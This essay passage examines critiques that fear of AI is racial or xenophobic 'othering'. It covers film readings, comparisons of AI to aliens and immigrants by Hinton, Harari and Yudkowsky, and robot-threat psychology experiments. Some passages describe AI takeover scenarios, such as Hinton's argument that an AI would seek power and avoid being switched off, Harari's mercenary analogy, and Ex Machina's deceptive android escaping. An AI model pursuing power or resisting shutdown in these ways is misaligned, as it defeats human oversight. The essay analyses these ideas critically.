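Cave and Dihal's second explanation is a problem for the othering critique. They write that when White people imagine superior beings overtaking them, they picture "superlatives of themselves", such as the hyper-masculine Arnold Schwarzenegger. If so, the audience fears someone like itself but stronger, rather than a despised foreigner. This explanation still involves prejudice, but against other human beings, whom the audience does not think capable of surpassing it.

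In *Ex Machina*, a programmer named Caleb has to judge whether the android Ava seems human even though he can see that she is a machine. She wins his trust, persuades him to help her escape and leaves him locked in. Caleb's mistake was to trust somebody who looked familiar and sympathetic, and more wariness of a strange mind would have helped him.

Cave and Dihal's remarks on intelligence also suggest why people in a former imperial power might fear a more intelligent machine. Colonisers held that less intelligent peoples were unfit to govern themselves and that more intelligent ones had a right to govern them. Rudyard Kipling called governing them a duty, "the white man's burden". Anyone who believes that intelligence gives a right to rule has to accept that a more intelligent machine would have the right to rule them. H. G. Wells imagined a similar reversal in *The War of the Worlds* (1898),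 whose narrator asks readers to remember what European settlers did to the Tasmanians before judging the Martians too harshly.

Giving up the belief that intelligence entitles people to rule would not remove the danger, though. The Tasmanians had never accepted that belief. They lost their island because the British wanted the land and had the means to take it, which is an example of capability combined with conflicting goals. Colonial history gives people reason to fear a stronger power out of guilt, but it also gives them a sound reason to fear one. It can't show whether an AI system would want anything the way the settlers wanted land.

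In *More than Skin Deep* (2021), the philosopher Shelley Park finds the despised foreigner in portrayals of AI. She agrees that Whiteness shapes how people picture AI but says that it comes in many forms, some of them hardly White at all. In the 1927 film *Metropolis*, the robot double of the saintly Maria dances in a club called Yoshiwara, after Tokyo's red-light district, and Park sees Orientalist and antisemitic imagery in the character. She also reads the Terminator as a "dark" figure, who moves through the shadows among metal androids with glowing red eyes and has come to murder the future mother of a white child who will save humanity. On her reading, the film is about savages overrunning a morally superior white race.

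Park also looks at gender. She counts fourteen figures with heavy brows, square jaws and broad shoulders among the top eighteen images in Cave and Dihal's second search, several of them posed like Rodin's *Thinker*. People who write about AI therefore imagine a solitary male reasoner, while companies more often sell obliging, soft-voiced assistants with women's names.

Cave and Dihal answered Park in *Race and AI* (2021). They accept that White machines vary, but argue that machines of other races are not allowed the same variety. In *Ex Machina*, Ava is eloquent and inventive, the Asian android Kyoko is a silent servant, and the Black android Jasmine has no head. Caleb at first thinks Kyoko is human, and he doesn't find it odd that an Asian woman would live as a silent servant. Cave and Dihal also follow the film scholar Richard Dyer in seeing the sculpted body of Schwarzenegger's Terminator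 as a sign of mind mastering matter. They add that Terminators can carry out their missions only by passing as White.

The same actor's muscles thus stand for savagery in one reading and for White self-mastery in the other. Neither article offers a way to decide between the readings, though the choice determines whether the film expresses fear of an inferior race or of a superior self. Cave and Dihal's broader claim, that the powerful, many-sided roles go to White machines, is easier to test, because a long list of older films with brilliant Black or Asian androids would count against it. They name some recent exceptions, including the Black android soldier in *Outside the Wire* (2021). In *Whiteness and Colourblindness*, Bayer (2022) makes a related call for finer distinctions among the racial and cultural identities of film robots.

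Quillette's *The White of the AI* (2021) is a harsher reply. It counts only 39 images in the 2020 paper and objects that the eighteen results for "artificial intelligence robot" show fewer than ten different robots, because several are the same machine from another angle. It argues that plastic is naturally white and that a white plastic robot suggests race no more than a white bathtub does. It also criticizes the paper for leaving out the Japanese roboticist Hiroshi Ishiguro, who builds robots that look like himself.

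Some of this criticism is fair, since two searches on one day are a small sample and repeated pictures make it smaller. But the article is wrong that Cave and Dihal leave out Pepper and the androids of *Westworld*, because their paper mentions both. The count of 39 omits the films and robots that they discuss but don't picture. The bathtub comparison is also weak. A bathtub has no face, and in experiments that Cave and Dihal cite, most people readily assigned a race to a robot with a human skin tone. Ishiguro's robots matter less than the article suggests, because Cave and Dihal limited their claim to the English-speaking West.

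The Quillette article also gives its own account of empire, in which any culture with superior technology can conquer one without it and race is incidental. Its author meant this as a rebuke to scholars of race, but people who worry about AI similarly believe that a large enough advantage in capability decides who rules, whatever the two sides look like.

### East Asian invaders and Chinese rivals

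Scholars use the term "techno-Orientalism" for Western images of East Asians as technologically advanced but cold, servile or less than fully human. Ming the Merciless is an early related figure. However, the films that Cave, Dihal and Park discuss seldom portray the machine that threatens to take over in this way. Dyer, whom Cave and Dihal cite, observes that *Blade Runner* uses East Asian characters as a background that makes its White leads look whiter, and the replicants are the whitest of all. In *Ex Machina* the Asian android is the servant. The robot Maria comes closest to being an Orientalized threat, and Park says she threatens people by seducing them.

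Fear of Chinese AI differs from AI risk concern because it is usually fear of a government. Someone who worries that Beijing will use AI for surveillance or war is worried about the people using the technology, while AI risk concern is about the system itself, whoever built it. A person who mainly wants China not to win has reason to speed up AI development at home, whereas a person who thinks the technology itself could escape control has reason to want everyone to slow down, including their own side.

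They can still mix, and governments may use one to hide the other. The literary scholar Louis Chude-Sokei, in an essay for the journal Glass Bead, suspects that Europe's interest in the ethics of AI anticipates China's stated ambition to lead the field. He compares Europe to nineteenth-century Britain, which in his view ended slavery mainly to gain a moral advantage over a rising United States. He offers little evidence for either motive. Even if he is right, a policy that is useful against a rival can still be a good idea, as abolishing slavery was.

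### Chude-Sokei on the first singularity

Chude-Sokei's main subject is the "singularity", the predicted moment when machines equal or surpass human minds. He begins with David Levy, the chess master and AI expert who wrote *Love and Sex with Robots* (2007). Levy predicted that the arrival of lifelike robots would feel as though "hordes of people" had emigrated from an unknown and distant land. Chude-Sokei thinks it significant that readers accept this comparison so easily. In his view, people understand robots mainly through race, sex, labour and immigration, and science fiction about machine revolts grew directly out of fears of slave reprisals, colonial resistance and workers' uprisings.

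The template could be quite literal, as in one of the essay's illustrations, a 1931 photograph of "Rastus Robot, the mechanical negro" re-enacting the legend of William Tell. Rastus fits Cave and Dihal's account, because they never denied that there were Black machines and said only that such machines get narrow, demeaning parts.

Levy's example is weak support for a theory of fear, however, because he looks forward to people marrying robots and cites interracial marriage as the precedent. People who welcome robots evidently compare them to immigrants as readily as people who dread them do, so the comparison alone doesn't show whether a writer is afraid.

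Chude-Sokei suggests that a singularity has already taken place. Slavery turned people into property, and when the law made them persons again, many white people reacted with what he calls the "fear and fervor of apocalypse". For the descendants of the enslaved, the world ended long ago, and he finds Black responses to predictions of another ending almost blasé. He adds that the category of person has proved elastic. The United States adopted the Fourteenth Amendment in 1868 to protect former slaves, and within fifteen years a railroad company successfully argued that it also covered "artificial persons".

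This scholarship is a useful corrective to writing that treats catastrophe as new to humanity. It also shows that confident claims about who can be a person have often been wrong. But the parallel with emancipation is a limited guide to what AI will do. Freed people wanted ordinary things like wages, land and reunion with their families. We can't assume a machine would want the same things, and we shouldn't assume it wouldn't just because it is a machine.

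### Chiang on Silicon Valley's devil

The science fiction writer Ted Chiang thinks people who warn about AI are unconsciously describing themselves. *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* (Chiang, 2017) starts from Elon Musk's example of an AI that is given the harmless job of picking strawberries and becomes dangerous as it redesigns itself. Chiang points out that technology companies also pursue one goal at the expense of everything else. In his view, billionaires expect a superintelligent AI to stop at nothing because that is how they behave, and they have made "a devil in their own image". He later told the interviewer Ezra Klein that most fears about AI are "best understood as fears about capitalism" (transcript on downes.ca).

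In Chiang's account, as in the films Cave and Dihal discuss, the monster resembles the person who fears it, but the resemblance is about business instead of race. Ali would reject this change, because he argues that describing the modern world as capitalist hides its racial foundations. In 2019 he made the same complaint about two other critics who regard the AI apocalypse as a distraction. If one belief can be explained as a disguise for capitalism or for White Crisis, and both explanations sound about equally plausible, then plausibility is weak evidence for either.

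Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex, made a similar complaint in *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018). He wrote that he is very reluctant to tell a patient she is projecting, because sometimes the husband she is worried about really is abusing the children. People can find a resemblance between almost any theory and its authors. Alexander's example is black holes, which swallow everything nearby much as star physicists swallow university budgets. He also says Chiang is wrong about where the fear of AI came from, since the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom and Yudkowsky developed the modern theory of AI risk, and Stephen Hawking and the philosopher David Chalmers endorsed it before the Silicon Valley tycoons did.

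Alexander is right about the origin of the theory, since Good's paper came out well before there were any internet billionaires. Chiang could still make the narrower claim that the idea became popular in Silicon Valley because it matched experience there. Even that claim has exceptions. Mark Zuckerberg, whose company's motto had been "move fast and break things", publicly called doomsday warnings about AI irresponsible in July 2017, a few months before Chiang's essay appeared.

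Chiang's comparison also works against his conclusion. If companies staffed by humans can pursue profit while disregarding things their own employees care about, then goal divergence is a familiar idea. A commenter on Slate Star Codex observed that likening AI to capitalism reassures only people who think capitalism is safe, and Chiang does not. His better argument, which another commenter quotes, is that superintelligence is so poorly defined that one could equally well imagine a benevolent genie or a mathematician absorbed in useless proofs. That is an objection to the forecast itself, and its validity doesn't depend on whether people in Silicon Valley are greedy.

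### What would count against these readings

All these scholars interpret films, images and texts, which is a reasonable way to find out what a picture means to people. But interpretation becomes unreliable when any picture could be read as support for the theory. Someone could test Cave and Dihal's claim by choosing a list of films before watching them, then asking several people who don't know the theory to record each machine's apparent race, intelligence and power. If White machines were no more likely than others to hold the powerful roles, the claim would be wrong. If the viewers could not agree on what race the Terminator appears to be, Park's reading and Cave and Dihal's would both be in doubt.

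Chude-Sokei's template would look less important if stories of machine revolt were just as common in countries that had little to do with Atlantic slavery or colonial rule. If academics who have never run a company are as alarmed about AI as the most ruthless executives, Chiang's idea of projection explains little.

Ali's theory makes the most predictions, although he hedges them. If White Crisis feeds concern about AI, the concern should be strongest among white people who feel that their status is slipping, and weaker in countries where white people were never dominant. It should also rise when racial hierarchies are challenged, even in years when AI makes little progress. If concern instead rose as AI systems became more capable, and was similar across racial groups among people who knew the same amount about AI, White Crisis would explain little of it.

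The policies that people worried about AI support are also evidence of their motives. If their fear were a strategy for preserving Western dominance, they should favour measures that keep Western companies and governments ahead, such as restrictions that bind only their rivals. Some proposals made in the name of safety do look like that, so Ali's suspicion of them is reasonable. But a worldwide halt would set back the leading American laboratories more than almost anyone else, so the people who call for one are the hardest to explain with his theory.

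## Do people who warn about AI describe it as an alien or an invader?

Several of the best-known people who warn about AI have called it an alien, and one has compared it to a wave of immigrants. Their words are more direct evidence for the othering critique than films are, because screenwriters may not share the fears they write about. The word "alien" is also loaded, because American immigration law uses it for people who are not citizens and science fiction has often given alien invaders the features of East Asians.

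Someone who compares AI to an alien may mean that it thinks in an unfamiliar way, that it is more powerful than people, that it intends harm, or that it comes from somewhere else. Xenophobic talk relies mainly on the last two ideas. A person can believe the first two without hostility, as when a chess player thinks a program plays strangely and will beat him.

### The second species argument

In *Gentleness and the artificial Other*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2024) gives what he considers the most succinct argument for AI risk. Its only premise is that artificial general intelligences (AGIs), systems with the full range of human intellectual abilities, would be like a second advanced species on Earth, more powerful than humans. The conclusion is "That's scary." Carlsmith often uses this argument when he has just two sentences to explain the risk. He calls it "very far from airtight logic"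 but values it as an intuition pump, a picture that makes a conclusion feel plausible before anyone has properly argued for it.

He also puts the point as advice to chimpanzees, who should be careful about inventing humans. The comparison is about power. Humans are among chimpanzees' closest living relatives, did not come from another world, and bear them no ill will, yet chimpanzees' survival now depends largely on what humans do with their forests.

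The argument leaves out what the second species would want. Chimpanzees would have little to fear from a powerful species that was devoted to them or had no use for their forests, so a defender has to add that the AIs' goals would differ from ours. The word "species" also suggests, without any argument, that all AIs would be on one side and all humans on the other. Different developers may build systems with different goals, and some might help people against the rest. Anyone who overlooks this may well be sorting the world into "us" and "them" out of habit, as the critics say.

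People who discuss AI risk also ask how we would feel if we learned that aliens were on their way to Earth. Carlsmith points out that the comparison is flawed because "we get to build the aliens". Developers can at least try to influence what an AI system wants, which we couldn't do with aliens already on their way.

### Yudkowsky's alien civilization

In a TIME article published on 29 March 2023, Eliezer Yudkowsky told readers to picture a hostile superhuman AI as "an entire alien civilization" that thinks at millions of times human speed and at first exists only inside computers. He told them not to picture a bookish mind that lives on the internet and sends malicious emails.

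Most of this description concerns power. "Alien" adds unfamiliar thinking. By "hostile", Yudkowsky meant the AI's effects rather than ill will, since just before this passage he had repeated his line about an AI that neither loves nor hates people. He also accepted that developers could in principle make an AI care about people, but said that nobody currently knew how, which is his answer to Carlsmith's point about building the aliens.

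Yudkowsky made three other comparisons in the same passage: a ten-year-old playing chess against the program Stockfish 15, the 11th century fighting the 21st, and *Australopithecus*, an early relative of humans, fighting *Homo sapiens*. The chess program is not a foreigner, and the armies of the two centuries could come from the same village. These comparisons convey the mismatch in power as well as the aliens do, so he could have left the aliens out without weakening his argument. Without them he might have lost some readers' attention, but readers who remember only the aliens may come away with a fear that his reasons don't support.

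### Hinton's alien beings

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize in 2024 for his work on artificial neural networks, has been comparing AI to aliens for more than three years. In May 2023, as he was leaving Google, he told Lazarus (2023), in *The godfather of AI*, that it was as if aliens had landed and people had not quite realised it because "they speak very good English". The comparison resembles a xenophobic pattern found in spy scares, where a foreigner passes for a native. Hinton's point was that fluent English hides how unfamiliar these systems are. That may well be true, but he could have said it without comparing them to aliens.

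Hinton went further in an August 2025 interview, quoted in Mint's *Godfather of AI warns AI systems are turning into 'alien beings'*, when he said people would be terrified if the James Webb telescope showed an alien invasion due in about ten years. An invasion implies both hostile intent and foreign origin. Hinton immediately added that "we're actually making these aliens", which withdraws the foreign origin but keeps the hostile intent. The comparison is unfair to his opponents because it presupposes that AI systems will try to take over, which is the point in dispute.

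Hinton's explanation of the danger does not rely on comparing AI to aliens. In a July 2025 interview titled "Are we creating alien beings?" (transcript in Digital Watch, 2025), he reasoned much as Omohundro had. He said an AI agent has to set itself subgoals, just as somebody travelling from Switzerland to North America must first get to an airport. Gaining power and staying switched on would be two such subgoals.

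He illustrated this with a tiger cub, which is cuddly now but will be dangerous when it grows up. Its owner has raised it at home, is fond of it, and does not fear it as a stranger. Her mistake would be to let affection distract her from how strong it will become.

Hinton's images could still affect his forecast. In the same interview he put the chance of catastrophe at about 20% within twenty years and admitted that such numbers are "all just gut feelings". Someone who pictures an invasion fleet may arrive at a higher number than someone who pictures a tiger cub. Jensen Huang, head of the chip company Nvidia, has attacked Hinton's estimates as having no basis in scientific research, according to Fakti.bg's *Geoffrey Hinton*. Hinton has more or less conceded that, but the lack of a scientific basis is no reason to prefer a lower number. Constantin (2026) reported in *'We're creating alien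 beings'* that Hinton has answered Huang and joined 400 scientists in calling for a global body to contain AI.

Critics who object to the word "alien" should also consider that Hinton calls AIs "alien beings". In the abstract of his MIT talk *Living with Alien Beings*, he dismisses the idea that AIs cannot have subjective experience, emotions or genuine desires, and promises a new way to think about coexisting with superintelligent AI. People who other a group usually play down its inner life, as Canning did with enslaved people. Hinton credits AIs with more of an inner life than many of his opponents do, and he fears them partly because he thinks they really want things.

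### Harari's immigrants

The historian Yuval Noah Harari has borrowed directly from the language of hostility to foreigners. In January 2026, he told an audience at the World Economic Forum in Davos that every country would soon face an immigration crisis caused by AI. The journalist Guyon Espiner also credits him with calling AI an "alien intelligence", though that phrase could mean only that AI thinks in unfamiliar ways.

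In a talk transcribed in Digital Watch's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* (2026), Harari described AIs as millions of immigrants who, instead of coming in fragile boats, could travel at the speed of light and would need no visas. Some would be useful as doctors and teachers, or even as border guards who kept human immigrants out. He then listed the usual complaints that immigrants might take jobs, change the local culture and be politically disloyal. He was "not sure that's true of all human immigrants" but said it would definitely be true of AIs. He also asked how parents who dislike their child dating an immigrant would feel about an AI boyfriend.

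Harari was partly mocking the politics of immigration. He remarked that the United States encourages other countries to close their borders to people and open them to American AI. Still, "not sure that's true of all" is a weak defence of human immigrants, because the complaints may still be true of many. He applied existing resentments of immigrants to AI without giving listeners who hold them any reason to give them up.

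Harari's argument depends little on where an AI comes from. An AI built at home could take just as many jobs and change the culture just as much. Only his complaint about loyalty depends on origin, and it concerns the foreigners who control the AI. He expected these to be corporations or governments in the United States or China, so the complaint is an ordinary worry about dependence on a foreign power.

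He wanted leaders to decide whether to recognise AIs as legal persons, with the right to own property and to sue. He said some countries already treat corporations, rivers or gods this way, but human executives or trustees make decisions for them, whereas an AI could make its own. A government would have to decide this even if every AI in the country had been built there.

Later in the session (World Economic Forum, *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity*, 2026), Harari told the story of how the Anglo-Saxons came to rule Britain. The king of the Britons was losing a war against the Picts and the Scots, so he hired Anglo-Saxon mercenaries. They won the war for him, noticed that the country was rich and its people weak and disunited, and took it over. Harari said leaders understand that human mercenaries have minds of their own and may rebel, but don't see that an AI they employ in a war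 could take power from them.

This story involves both hostile intent and foreign birth. It also resembles the story opponents of immigration tell about foreign workers who come to do a job and end up taking over the country. But armed men don't have to be foreign to betray the ruler who depends on them, as Caligula's guards show.

Harari's two comparisons also conflict. He compares AI to immigrants who are dangerous because they obey a master overseas, and to mercenaries who are dangerous because they stop obeying the man who hired them. AI risk concern is about the second danger, which building AI at home would not prevent.

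### Fellow creatures and factories

Carlsmith tries to describe AI as strange without making it an enemy. He calls AI an "Other" in the sense that nature, a partner or a friend is an Other, something beyond oneself that one has yet to discover. He says he does not mean an outgroup, or a colonised or oppressed people. He wishes there were more room for curiosity and reverence towards AI, and suggests "fellow-creature" as an alternative to "tool" and "competitor".

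Carlsmith takes his warning about where this could lead from Werner Herzog's documentary *Grizzly Man*. Timothy Treadwell spent thirteen summers among Alaska's grizzly bears, spoke of his love for them, and refused to carry bear spray or put an electric fence around his camp. In 2003 a bear killed and ate him and his girlfriend. One of the men who cleaned up the site said Treadwell had acted as though the bears were people in bear costumes. Carlsmith expects AI systems to wear human costumes, because developers will train them to seem like people and a system might have its own reasons to seem more human than it is. The word "alien" is therefore legitimate as a reminder not to trust a system merely because it talks like a friend.

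Carlsmith also criticises people on his own side. Herzog saw only indifference and "a half-bored interest in food" in the faces of Treadwell's bears. Carlsmith thinks people who worry about AI often describe it in the same way, particularly when they talk about a "paper-clipper", an imaginary AI that destroys humanity to make more paperclips. They present it as an empty machine, so that being killed by it sounds like being "killed by a factory". He accepts that they do this to stop people from assuming that only a conscious system could be dangerous. But he argues that some dangerous systems might be conscious, just as human murderers have souls and enemy soldiers have anxious mothers.

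The othering critique applies better to descriptions of AI as a mindless optimizer than to most of the talk about aliens, because wartime propaganda has often made enemies seem mindless so that nobody would pity them. Replacing "alien" with "optimizer" would therefore not fix the problem and might make it worse. Carlsmith does not conclude that the danger is imaginary. He thinks people sometimes have to defend themselves against someone while still recognising that he has a mind.

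Hinton now also uses a friendlier comparison. At a 2026 Toronto conference, he said people should think of "AIs as our mothers and us as the babies", as BetaKit's *AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton says we must convince AI that it's our* reports. A baby is one of the few examples he can find of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one. He wants developers to give superintelligent AI something like a maternal instinct rather than keep trying to make it a submissive assistant. He also expects caring AIs to protect people from rogue ones, which doesn't fit the picture of humans and AIs as opposing species.

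The mother in Hinton's proposal is at least as powerful as the invader, and her way of thinking might be just as unfamiliar to the baby, but she has a different attitude to the weaker party. Someone who feared AI because it was foreign would be unlikely to propose it as a parent, so the proposal is some evidence that Hinton fears what AI will want. Nobody knows how to produce a maternal instinct in AI reliably, and Hinton called the idea only "the best I can do here, so far". This kinship also demands a lot of AIs, since he wants them to care more about people than about themselves. A critic could fairly ask how far that is from the "slave complexes" of Asimov's robots.

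Hinton admits that he is partial to humans. The Guardian's headline for its October 2026 interview with him quoted him as "willing to be selfish and choose humans", according to *AI Godfather*, a post by reinheitsgebot (2026) on the link-sharing site Drudge Retort. That plainly supports Hanson's critique. But the reason Hinton gave for alarm in the same interview was that if AI takes over, "you don't get a second chance", as quoted in Common Dreams' *Godfather of AI Denounces Trump as a 'Corrupt, Senile Felon'*. Someone with no preference for humans could check whether that is true, though they might not be alarmed if it were.

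## Do people react to AI as they react to an outgroup?

Hinton has compared AI to aliens and Harari has compared it to immigrants, but their comparisons don't show what makes people afraid. Experimenters can get closer to an answer by describing a machine in two ways, showing each description to a randomly chosen group, and comparing how alarmed the groups are. Psychologists have run experiments like this with robots since at least 2011, taking most of their theories and questionnaires from research on prejudice between human groups.

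### Two kinds of threat

Intergroup threat theory, which Walter Stephan and colleagues developed in the 1990s, holds that people turn against an outgroup partly because they feel that it threatens their own group. A realistic threat is a perceived danger to the group's safety, jobs or resources, as when residents of a town expect newcomers to take their jobs. A symbolic threat is a perceived danger to the group's values or identity, as when residents expect newcomers to end the town's customs. Robot researchers often call the symbolic kind "identity threat", and they measure it by asking people whether robots undermine what is special about being human.

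The word "realistic" is misleading, because it describes the kind of harm people expect, not whether they are right to expect it. A false rumour about foreigners stealing jobs creates a realistic threat in this sense, and so does an invading army. So if people see AI as a realistic threat, it doesn't follow that they are prejudiced against it. AI risk concern is about survival and power, so it would be a response to a realistic threat on the largest possible scale. Discomfort at no longer being the cleverest beings on Earth would be a response to a symbolic threat.

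If fear of AI is mainly a reaction to an outgroup, people should react to a machine's group membership even when its power and goals stay the same, and symbolic threat should account for much of their fear.

### Human prejudices applied to robots

The psychologist Henri Tajfel found that people favour their own group even when the groups are arbitrary. Kuchenbrandt, Eyssel and colleagues (2011), in *Minimal group*, tested this with NAO, a small humanoid robot. They presented NAO to some of their 45 participants as a member of their own group and to the others as a member of a different group. People who shared a group with NAO rated it more favourably, saw it as more human-like, and were more willing to interact with robots in general. Group membership affected how people responded, but the result also shows that people can easily be led to treat a robot as part of their own group.

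*Social categorization of social robots* (Eyssel and Kuchenbrandt 2012) tested whether a robot's supposed nationality affects how people judge it. According to *Robot prejudice* (Jarrett 2012), 78 German students saw identical pictures of a robot. Half read that it was called Armin and came from Germany, and half that it was called Arman, a typical Turkish name, and came from a Turkish university. Those who read about Armin thought the robot was warmer and better designed and had more of a mind. They also felt closer to it and were more willing to live with it. Some may have trusted German engineering, which could explain the ratings for design but hardly those for warmth. Jarrett regretted that the study had not measured the students' attitudes to Turkish people, which would have shown whether unprejudiced students also preferred Armin.

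In *Robots and racism*, Bartneck, Yogeeswaran and colleagues (2018) tested whether people extend racial bias to robots. They used a computer game that other psychologists had devised in 2002 to study police shootings. The player sees a man holding a gun or a harmless object, such as a wallet, and must quickly decide whether to shoot. In the original experiment, American players were faster to shoot armed Black men than armed White men, and faster to spare unarmed White men than unarmed Black men. Bartneck and colleagues added pictures of the NAO robot in different human skin tones. Their participants, 163 people according to Fleming (2019), showed a similar bias against robots with dark skin.

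Critics objected that the participants may have had human stereotypes in mind, because they had rated Black and White Americans before playing and had seen humans and robots in the same game. Addison, Yogeeswaran and Bartneck (2019), in *Robots Can Be More Than Black And White*, therefore repeated the game with 106 Americans, using only robots and leaving questions about race until the end. The bias remained, with an eta squared (roughly the share of the variation in results that a factor accounts for) of 0.066. Players took 5 to 8 milliseconds longer to spare an unarmed black robot than an unarmed white one, but they shot armed robots of both colours equally fast and made no more mistakes with one colour than the other.

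When Addison and colleagues added brown robots in a second experiment with 312 people, the effect fell to 0.008 and narrowly missed statistical significance. They suspected that the additional colour had weakened the bias, although earlier experiments with human targets had found a bias against Black men even when Latino and Asian men also appeared. Because the miss was narrow, the result is weak evidence that the bias had disappeared, but it suggests that the effect is fragile.

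These experiments support Cave and Dihal's claim that people see race in machines. In the first of the 2019 experiments, 86% of participants assigned the robots a race, even though "does not apply" was the first answer listed. Addison and colleagues also cite research by Strait and others, who found that people commenting on very lifelike robots dehumanized those with Asian or Black features more often than those with White features. Robert Sparrow, who worked on the 2018 study, called for more experiments of this kind in a later paper, *Do robots have race?*, partly because robots have historically been associated with slaves.

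However, people in these studies were applying prejudices about human groups to robots that resembled members of those groups. They treated Armin and the white NAO comparatively well, although these were also machines. An American who feared AI only because of such prejudices should feel at ease with a Californian chatbot that speaks fluent English, yet many of the systems that alarm people fit that description.

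*Skin-Deep Bias* (2026), a study of AI job interviewers, concludes from earlier research that the effects also vary with how noticeable an identity is and how much is at stake. In one of the experiments it reviews, the race and gender of an on-screen interviewer had no overall effect on how fair people thought it was.

### Lifelike robots that outperform people

Testing whether people see machines themselves as a threatening outgroup requires varying something other than nationality or skin colour. In *The Interactive Effects of Robot Anthropomorphism and Robot Ability on Perceived Threat*, Yogeeswaran, Złotowski and colleagues (2016) varied how human a robot looked and how capable it was. They showed 311 Americans a four-minute documentary-style video that included an interview with a robot. Some participants saw NAO, which clearly looks like a machine. Others saw Geminoid HI-2, which has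 skin, hair and clothes and is a copy of Hiroshi Ishiguro, a roboticist and one of the researchers. Participants heard either that the new robots could lift weights, play tennis and chess, and solve problems, or that they could do these things better than humans.

The participants then rated robots in general on two seven-point scales, one for realistic threat and one for identity threat, which the researchers had adapted from questionnaires about ethnic and national groups. Among those told that robots could outperform humans, realistic threat averaged 4.88 with the lifelike robot and 4.25 with NAO, and identity threat averaged 4.56 and 3.65. These gaps are about half a standard deviation or slightly more. Among those told nothing about how robots compared with humans, threat ratings were about the same for the two robots. The interaction between looks and ability had an eta squared of 0.02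 on both scales.

These results fit poorly with the simplest version of the othering critique, because people found the less humanlike robot less threatening. Yogeeswaran and colleagues explain them with another idea from research on prejudice, that an outgroup can threaten people's sense of being distinctive if it resembles them too closely. A critic could adopt this explanation and say that people fear AI as a rival too much like themselves. But a critic who treats both difference and resemblance as signs of othering needs to say in advance which should matter in a given case, or no result could count against the theory.

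The experiment doesn't give defenders of AI risk concern much support either. A NAO that could outperform humans didn't worry participants more than a NAO that merely performed the same tasks, and the average realistic threat was slightly lower. If people were reasoning about capability, the more capable robot should have worried them more. Perhaps the participants didn't believe that NAO could outperform humans. In a pilot study with 85 other people, the researchers checked that viewers thought both robots could perform the tasks, but not that they thought both could beat a human. Being good at tennis and chess is also very different from being able to resist human control.

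Psychologists have noticed that resembling humans can make robots either more or less welcome. *"Danger, Will Robinson!"* (Vanman and Kappas, 2019), a review of this research, describes this as an apparent paradox. People may feel more empathy for a lifelike robot and treat it more like a member of their own group, but such a robot also challenges human distinctiveness and makes people suspect deception.

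Some fear of robots is fear of the people who might misuse them. Francesco Ferrari and colleagues describe a Japanese study that collected comments from 900 people who had watched videos of robots in everyday life. Many worried that robots would endanger human relationships and identity, and many worried that somebody would use robots for evil. A person can have the second worry without seeing the robot as an "other".

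### Robots that can disobey

Złotowski, Yogeeswaran and Bartneck (2017), in *Can we control it?*, tested something closer to the argument about AI risk. They showed Americans a video of robots doing various tasks. They told some participants that the robots were autonomous and could disregard human commands, and told others that the robots could only obey. The participants who thought the robots could disobey saw robots in general as a greater realistic and identity threat. They also disliked robots more and were more opposed to robotics research.

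This result is consistent with both sides' views. Defenders worry about systems that people can't correct or switch off, so they would expect a robot that can refuse orders to alarm people. A critic who thinks people fear a slave revolt would expect the same reaction, because such a robot resembles the disobedient servants of *R.U.R.*

Złotowski and colleagues found that both realistic threat and identity threat could account for the link between robots' autonomy and people's hostility to them, but realistic threat was often the stronger explanation. That favours the defenders a little, because people seem to have been thinking mostly about jobs, resources and safety. However, the argument from capability and goals gives no reason to expect any rise in identity threat, so critics can fairly point to that rise. This kind of analysis can also mislead, because people who already dislike robots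 may agree with every negative statement about them on a questionnaire, which would make the threats look like causes of the dislike.

### Autonomy without feelings, and feelings without autonomy

Describing a machine as autonomous may also lead people to think it has feelings. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2026) describes four experiments meant to separate the two perceptions. The 2,702 American participants read about an imaginary assistant called Corion that does calculations, searches for information and writes summaries.

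The autonomous Corion could turn itself on and pursue its own goals. When a cool breeze blew through the room, it switched itself on and decided to read about wind and heat instead of doing its calculations. The version without autonomy stayed off until someone needed it. The sentient Corion felt intense pleasure at the breeze and was content for the rest of the day, while the version without sentience felt nothing. All participants then read that Corion's boss had blamed it for a mistake and made it work overtime, and they answered questions about Corion and about AI in general.

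The first experiment, with 254 people, varied only autonomy. Describing Corion as more autonomous raised ratings of its autonomy from 12 to 75 on a scale of 0 to 100. It also raised people's belief that AI in general might be harmful by about half a point on a seven-point scale (Cohen's d = 0.28, meaning the two groups differed by 28% of a standard deviation). The second experiment, with 256 people, varied only sentience and produced a similar rise in perceived harm (d = 0.32).

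The third and fourth experiments, with 741 and 1,451 people, used all four combinations of autonomy and sentience. Autonomy increased perceived harm both times, but sentience no longer had any effect. Pauketat and colleagues think that people in the second experiment may have assumed that a being with feelings also acts on its own, and worried about its independence rather than its feelings.

The last two experiments come close to testing the effect of strangeness with autonomy held fixed. A machine that enjoys a breeze is more like us than one that feels nothing, so if strangeness were frightening, an autonomous Corion without feelings should have seemed more dangerous than an autonomous Corion with them. It didn't in either experiment. The test is imperfect, because the sentient Corion also had "unlimited sensing capacities", which no human has. Still, fear was more closely tied to autonomy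 than to strangeness.

The same results count against the idea that people expect machines to take revenge. An overworked assistant that can suffer has more reason to take revenge than one that can't, but Corion's feelings did not consistently make people more afraid of AI.

Autonomy also made people more inclined to say that AIs deserve respect and fair treatment. In the first experiment, this effect was somewhat larger than the effect on perceived harm. These participants became more worried about AIs but also more considerate of them, which is not how othering usually works. Corion's unfair boss may have encouraged their sympathy, although the boss behaved the same way in every version of the story.

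One result fits the critics' account better. After reading about a single assistant, Corion, whose worst act was to abandon its calculations to read about wind and heat, participants became more worried about AI in general. Pauketat and colleagues compare this to judging a whole human group by one of its members. The generalization could be reasonable if Corion showed what developers can now build, but Corion was imaginary, so participants had learned nothing about real systems.

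The effect of autonomy on fear was also small, however well the descriptions worked. In the largest experiment, autonomy accounted for about 0.3% of the variation in perceived harm, so nearly all the differences between participants had other sources.

Autonomy never made people more willing to ban advanced AI. Sentience made them more willing in the second experiment, less willing in the third, and neither more nor less willing in the fourth. The questions covered bans on AI-enhanced humans and on developing sentience in AI, so they were a poor measure of whether people alarmed by autonomous AI would want to restrict it.

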